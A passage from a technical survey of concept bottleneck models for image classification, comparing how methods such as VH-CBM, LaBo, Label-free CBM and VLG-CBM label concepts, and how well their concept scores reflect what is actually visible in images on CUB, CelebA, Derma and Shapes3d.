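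On CUB, class accuracy depends only weakly on the quality of the concept labels. When the labels come from InternVL3.5, a cheaper open model, instead of GPT-4.1, concept AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.74, but class accuracy falls only from 73.70% to 71.40%. On ImageNet, whose classes are more numerous and varied, accuracy falls from 72.18% to 56.76%. De Santis and colleagues suspect that CUB is more prone to leakage because telling its classes apart takes less information. They also concede that their concept layer is itself a black box, and that no systematic method exists to check whether it has learned the intended concept or something that merely occurs alongside it.

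### A small number of human labels

A model's labels can be wrong in ways that only a comparison with people's labels would reveal. Another approach is to have people label a few images and use their answers to label the rest.

Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed an early method in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*. They compared CLIP's scores with expert labels and found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main body colour to its other parts as well. They then added a correction to each score, computed by a small trained layer from CLIP's patch features.

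Training combines three goals. The corrected scores should match the concept labels for the few images per class that have them, predict the class, and be similar for images of the same class but different for images of different classes. The last goal extends the concept labels to images without them.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, corrected | Class accuracy, CLIP | Class accuracy, corrected |
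|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (312 concepts) | 24.43% | 63.53% | 75.84% | 81.45% |
| RIVAL, everyday objects and animals (18) | 58.85% | 77.48% | 95.63% | 98.47% |
| AwA2, animals (85) | 49.02% | 81.13% | 90.14% | 93.20% |

The concept accuracies are more useful for comparison than as absolute values, since random guessing would get 50% on yes-or-no questions. The gains are large, but rewarding similar scores within a class also ties the scores more closely to the class. For example, it pulls the "curved beak" score of a sleeping curlew towards that of a curlew in profile. On CUB, the corrected bottleneck beats the 79.21% accuracy of an ordinary classifier with the same type of image encoder, so the scores may contain species information beyond the concepts.

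Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, spread the labels in a different way. Their model, VH-CBM, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts values for new points from nearby points with known values. The points are CLIP's image vectors. The influence of a labelled image $z'$ on a new image $z$ depends on their similarity

$$K(z,z')=\alpha^2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

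where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\rho$ determines how quickly influence fades with distance. With $\alpha=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, an image at distance 0.3 has a similarity of 0.84 and one at distance 1 has 0.14. If the close image shows a curved beak and the distant one doesn't, the model will lean towards "curved". It will also be less certain about images that are far from all labelled ones.

VH-CBM takes the meaning of "curved beak" entirely from people's labels and never compares the image with a phrase. This avoids the problem that CLIP's text vector may point in the wrong direction. The model also works with DINOv3, an image encoder without a text encoder. On CUB, its concept predictions are better with DINOv3 than with CLIP.

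Debole and colleagues use a label budget equal to 340 fully labelled images in every test. They start with 40 fully labelled images, then add five rounds in which people label the image-concept pairs the model is least certain about. This budget equals 0.71% of the training images in Shapes3d, 1.4% in CelebA, 4.8% in Derma (a set of skin lesions) and 7.0% in CUB. For CUB's 112 concepts, people must still provide about 38,000 yes-or-no labels.

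The table lists the average F1 score for the concepts, then the calibration error. To compute the error, Debole and colleagues sort the images by score and keep a running sum of the differences between the true label (0 or 1) and the score. The error is the range of this sum, divided by the number of images. For score A in the five-bird example, the error would be 0.61.

| Method | Shapes3d | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
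|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 0.56 / 0.89 | 0.55 / 0.77 | 0.42 / 0.86 | 0.56 / 0.80 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.57 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.14 | 0.48 / 0.21 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54 / 0.31 | 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.42 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.23 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, same label budget | 0.77 / 0.39 | 0.60 / 0.31 | 0.56 / 0.40 | 0.70 / 0.32 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, same label budget | 0.91 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.04 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.82 / 0.02 |
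| Ordinary bottleneck, all labels | 0.99 / 0.38 | 0.77 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.41 | 0.86 / 0.32 |

VH-CBM has the best concept scores of all the methods without full labels, and on Derma it slightly beats the model with full labels. The AUROC shows the same pattern. On CelebA it is 0.82 for VH-CBM, 0.68 for Label-free CBM and 0.66 for LaBo. The label-free models score far higher here than in the group's 2025 comparison. This supports the suspicion that the earlier figures measured something else.

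VH-CBM's calibration advantage over LaBo means little, because raw CLIP scores are not probabilities. A linear probe trained on the same labels is a better comparison. The probe's calibration error is close to VH-CBM's on Shapes3d (0.02) and Derma (0.07), but higher on CelebA (0.28) and CUB (0.23). The Gaussian process makes the scores more trustworthy as probabilities on CelebA and CUB.

The labels seem to affect the F1 score more than the Gaussian process does. With DINOv3, the linear probe matches or beats VH-CBM on CelebA and Derma. Letting the model choose which concepts people label adds one to three points with CLIP, but with DINOv3 random choice does as well or better on all four datasets. This agrees with the probe results on coloured shapes.

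CelebA and Shapes3d provide the clearest evidence that scores follow a concept's presence in the image, because their labels differ between images of the same class. The result on CUB is harder to interpret because the nearest labelled photograph will often show the same or a related species. If the 112 attributes are the usual class-level labels, copying them from that photograph gives the right answers even when the bird's beak is hidden.

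VLG-CBM's results fit this interpretation. Its F1 is 0.79 on CUB but at most 0.54 on the other datasets. Debole and colleagues gave the detector the class label along with each image, and labels that depend on the species will agree well with class-level attributes regardless of what the detector finds in the image.

VH-CBM's class predictions may also rely partly on leakage, meaning information that the concept names don't cover. On CUB, its class F1 is 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary bottleneck with all labels, even though its concept F1 is slightly lower. Its scores are also less cleanly separated, with a disentanglement of 0.56 compared with 0.75. However, the two models use different image encoders, which could explain the difference in class F1. Shuffling each concept's labels across images before fitting the Gaussian process would show how much of VH-CBM's accuracy doesn't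 depend on what the labels mean.

### Which claims the methods support

The methods address different parts of the problem, and each comes with different tests:

| Method | Presence | Grounding | Use by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILI | Weak support: AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 within a class | Weak support: maps fit the concept's outline slightly better | No test with random phrases |
| VLG-CBM, as published | Doubtful: labels depend on the species | Little support: most of the score remains after deletion | Contradicted: random names classify about as well |
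| M-CBM | Indirect support: scores match GPT-4.1's labels, which often differ from people's | No test of the final scores | Partial support: real names do better with three to five concepts |
| VH-CBM | Good support on CelebA and Shapes3d, unclear on CUB | No test | No test with random labels |

Only CHILI has been tested by comparing photographs of the same class with and without a visible concept. The same test could be run on M-CBM and VH-CBM without changing the models, since it needs only their scores. For VH-CBM on CUB, it would also require image-level labels in training.
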